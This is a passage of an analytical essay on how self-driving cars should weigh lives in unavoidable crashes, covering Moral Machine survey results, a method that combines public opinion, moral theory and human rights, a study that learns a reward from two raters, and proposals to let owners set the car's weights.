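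Even a large effect doesn't determine a weight. We could infer from an effect of 0.5 for age that people usually save the younger person, but not how many older people they would let die to do it. Also, the website's visitors were volunteers, so they may not represent their countries.

Answers also differed between countries. People in poorer countries were more lenient towards pedestrians who crossed illegally, and the preference for the young was weaker in a group of mostly East Asian and Islamic countries. If a responsibility discount followed local opinion, someone crossing illegally might get more protection in one country than in another. Hölzer asks whether companies would then need different software for each country. He also notes that too few people in African countries took part for the researchers to identify an African group.

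### When people can refuse to choose

Critics object that the website gave people no way to refuse to rank lives by age and status. Someone who thought a doctor and a homeless man should have equal protection still had to choose between them. Jean-François Bonnefon, one of the psychologists behind the project, has explained that the team included social status to show the limits of using such experiments to guide policy.

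Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray tested the objection in 2020 with fewer than 1,000 people. When participants had to choose a side, 79.7% saved the person of higher status. When they could also ask the car to treat both sides equally, only 12.7% wanted it to favour higher status. On age, 61.1% chose equal treatment. But 53.1% still preferred to save people who had obeyed the traffic rules, which suggests that many people consider responsibility more relevant than status.

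Equal treatment is harder to interpret when one side has more people. It could mean that the car should ignore numbers and perhaps toss a coin, or that each person should count the same, which would favor the larger group. Someone who chose the equality option might have meant either, so a designer can't derive a rule about numbers from that answer.

Researchers get closer to a usable weight when they ask about risks, because they can find the point at which a person switches between options, as De Melo and colleagues tried to do. Krügel and Uhl surveyed people about ordinary traffic, so respondents did not have to imagine choosing a victim. Most respondents cared about more than minimizing the number of accidents. This is evidence against a function that only counts collisions, but it is consistent with many other functions.

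### Combining opinion, theory and human rights

Surveys can show what people think, but a majority may be wrong. In their 2025 book *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair propose a method that uses public opinion without letting it decide alone. They build on a procedure that Julian Savulescu, Christopher Gyngell and Guy Kahane published in 2021. That procedure adapts John Rawls's idea of reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts her principles and judgements about cases until they fit together.

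The procedure starts with surveys, which researchers check for bias and leading questions. They then compare the results with moral theories that have survived decades of criticism. The better a policy fits public preferences and these theories, the more support it has. Paulo and Kirchmair add human rights as a tie-breaker when this comparison gives no clear result.

Paulo and Kirchmair use age as an example. Visitors to the Moral Machine favoured the young, but most of Bigman and Gray's participants preferred to ignore age when given that option. Ethical theories also disagree, since Kantian ethics forbids such distinctions, while a utilitarian might save younger people because they have more years to live. Paulo and Kirchmair settle the disagreement by appealing to the right to equality, which in most jurisdictions includes a ban on age discrimination, and conclude that the car should ignore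 age.

Hölzer welcomes the use of human rights but thinks Paulo and Kirchmair may have misread an important survey result, and he says the point needs clarification. They argue that the preference for saving more people persists when participants can choose equal treatment. They cite Bigman and Gray as finding that 81.6% still wanted to save as many lives as possible and only 17.9% preferred equal treatment. Hölzer reads the study's supplementary data as showing the reverse, with 81.6% for equal treatment and 17.9% for saving more lives. If he is right, Paulo and Kirchmair lose much of their evidence for what they call perhaps the most important finding of their book.

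The method also doesn't specify how to balance theories against judgements. In Rawls's version, the two correct each other. Hölzer objects that Paulo and Kirchmair seem to add them together instead. Suppose 70% of the public supports a policy that only one of three serious theories accepts, while 40% supports another policy that two of the theories accept. Somebody has to decide how much public support one theory's acceptance is worth. The need for the same kind of exchange rate makes it hard to average over moral theories.

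Human rights can rule out a policy without showing which of the remaining ones is best. In the crossing case, everyone has a right to life and none of the options depends on anyone's age or sex, so human rights don't determine which to choose. Paulo and Kirchmair's recommendations don't either. They want cars to reduce risk, save the greatest number, respect traffic rules and interfere as little as possible. Swerving onto the pavement has the fewest expected deaths, but it interferes the most with someone who was safe. Hölzer uses the same list to defend his view that cars should brake by default.

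He also objects that the surveys describe cars that don't exist. Participants learn exactly who will die and what each person is like, while current systems can't reliably detect age or status. He wants policymakers to rely on studies that include such limits. This seems right for rules about how cars should drive, but an unrealistic question can still test a principle. If people reject weighting lives by status even when the car knows everyone's status for certain, better sensors won't give a company a reason to do so.

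### Learning values from two people's choices

Engineers can also skip the written specification and have software learn from people's judgements. Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *The Ethical Decision Head*, tried this with a component that takes control when braking can't prevent a collision. It then chooses whether to stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. They trained it by reinforcement learning with the reward

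$$R = 0.3\,R_{\text{base}} + 0.7\,R_{\text{learned}}$$

Here *R*<sub>base</sub> covers basic safety rules and *R*<sub>learned</sub> is a neural network's estimate of how ethical an action would seem to people. An optional third term for explicit moral rules is off by default.

To train the network, they showed people pairs of manoeuvres and asked which was more ethically appropriate. They then fitted the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning such comparisons into scores:

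$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_A - R_B)}}$$

If people choose A over B in half of the comparisons, A and B get the same score. If they choose A in 73% of them, A's score is about 1 higher than B's.

Only two people supplied these judgements. Both came from a college population and had never formally studied Kantian or utilitarian ethics. The experiment used 200 written scenarios, each reduced to 40 numbers such as the car's speed and the number of pedestrians in each direction. The team kept 40 of the 200 scenarios for testing.

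The researchers had also written a codebook that gave the correct action in each scenario under two theories. The utilitarian answer was the action that hit the fewest pedestrians. The Kantian answer was always to stay on course, which is a crude version of Kant's ethics. Software could give that answer without any information about the scenario, so the team used it only to check that training worked. The optional Kantian term penalises swerving into a pedestrian on the grounds that this uses the person as a means, but the swerve would succeed just as well if nobody were there.

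With human feedback, the software gave the utilitarian answer in 42.5% of test scenarios. When the team removed the feedback and trained the software directly on the reward from the simulated environment, accuracy peaked at 90.3%. The version with feedback never swerved left. Swerving left was the utilitarian answer in half of all 200 scenarios, so software that always did so would have scored 50% on the full set.

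Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the raters rewarded self-sacrifice and that the software learned this preference faithfully. They also see signs of omission bias, the tendency to judge harmful actions more harshly than equally harmful inaction. The experiment gives little support to either explanation, though both are possible. Omission bias doesn't easily explain why the software swerved right. The researchers also say the learned reward overfits noise in the raters' preferences, which would mean the software didn't learn the raters' values faithfully. They don't report how often the raters chose each kind of action, and they acknowledge that the result may reflect only these two people.

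The accuracy figures are also hard to compare. A score of 42.5% is 17 of the 40 test scenarios, but 90.3% does not correspond to a whole number of scenarios, so it may come from a different measurement. More importantly, both scores measure agreement with the researchers' utilitarian codebook. Software that perfectly predicted the raters' choices in new scenarios could still score badly against the codebook, so if the aim is to follow the raters, the software should be tested on those predictions instead.

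### What a learned reward leaves unstated

When a system learns values from people's judgements, its designer still has to specify values through other decisions. Mbrice and colleagues chose the raters, the questions, the facts in each scenario, and the weights of 0.3 and 0.7. The raters had no say in those weights. The meaning of the weights also depends on the scale of each reward, just as the meaning of a weight in the Munich planner depends on the exponent *γ*.

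The Bradley–Terry model also assumes that the more consistently people choose one outcome over another, the larger the gap in value between them. Suppose 99% of raters prefer a clean stop to one that scratches a parked car, while 80% prefer one death to two. The model gives the scratch a gap of about 4.6 and the second death a gap of about 1.4. A car that added up these scores would let a second person die to avoid scratching a parked car. The scratch gets the larger gap because people agree on easy choices even when little is at stake.

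Engineers can correct this by asking raters to compare scratches with deaths directly. They can also ask about risks, such as whether a scratch that is sure to happen is worse than a one-in-a-million chance of a death. This is close to how von Neumann and Morgenstern measured utility, and it gives the gaps between utilities a clear meaning. But someone still has to make the difficult comparison, and this method only moves that job from the engineers to the raters.

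Judgements also leave out people's reasons. Suppose a rater says the car should brake in the crossing case. She might think that the crossers should bear the risk because they crossed on red, that directing danger at someone is worse than letting it continue, or that the car should protect whoever faces the highest risk. All three reasons support braking here, but they support different choices when the case changes.

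| Reason for braking | If the two crossers have a green light | If ten people cross on red, each with a 0.20 risk |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility discount of 0.5 | Pavement | Pavement |
| Weight of 1.5 on danger steered at anyone | Brake | Pavement |
| Lowest risk for whoever is most at risk | Brake | Brake |

A network trained only on the original case could learn any of these rules, or one that no rater would accept. Asking about both variations would distinguish the three rules, so well-chosen questions can recover part of an unstated specification. Two raters and 200 scenarios are unlikely to cover everything that happens on a road.

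Disagreement among raters creates a further problem. If one rater always wants the car to brake and another always wants it to hit the barrier, the model gives the two options equal scores, though neither rater thinks they are equally good. If a hundred raters split 60 to 40, the software would follow the majority every time. That may be a fair way to decide, but it is a voting rule, which the engineers adopted when they pooled the answers.

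Human judgement is still useful despite these problems. A reward learned from it can reveal distinctions that a designer overlooked, and engineers can compare the reward's predictions with a written rule to find cases where the rule seems wrong. The learned reward works less well as a replacement for the rule, because it comes with no recorded reasons that a regulator or an injured pedestrian could check.

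### Letting owners choose

If reasonable people disagree about the weights, each owner could choose her own. Philosophers have imagined a dial in the car that runs from full protection for the passenger to full protection for everyone else. The car would then match its owner's values, and the company would not impose its own values on millions of people.

The people at risk can object that they never agreed to her choice. A pedestrian can't set the dial on an approaching car or see how it is set. Under the UK's draft principles, vehicles should behave in ways that other road users can understand, which would be harder if two identical cars responded differently to the same person.

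Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues apply their distinction to Himmelreich's case of someone late for a meeting who can pay to override some of a car's safety features. Whether she should pay is a moral question for her, but whether anyone should be able to buy the override is a political one, because the answer affects everyone on the road. They don't settle the political question by appealing to the owner's freedom.

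Luo and Mei, in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Function Without High-Order Moral Algorithms?*, want the government to impose a single ethical standard on the whole industry. They think wide and thorough discussion can remove disagreement about what it should contain. That seems optimistic given the surveys, but a legislature can adopt a standard while people still disagree about it, as it does with speed limits.

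A compromise would let owners choose any passenger weight *w* from 0 to 1, so they could accept more risk for the sake of others but never less. This fits Kauppinen's view that people may volunteer to be sacrificed but may not protect themselves at a stranger's expense. Yet the owner's choice can still affect third parties. In the crossing case, a car that adds up everyone's risk hits the barrier if *w* is 0.8 and swerves to the pavement if *w* is 0.9, so a small change in the setting moves the danger from the owner to a bystander. If the software also bars swerving at bystanders, every setting in the range sends the car into the barrier.

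The owner may not be the person in the car, either. A parent's generous setting would also apply to a child in the back seat, who never agreed to it. In a robotaxi, the company owns the car and the passenger may ride in it only once. The company could offer a higher *w* for an extra fee, but the pedestrians who would bear the risk could not bid against the passenger.
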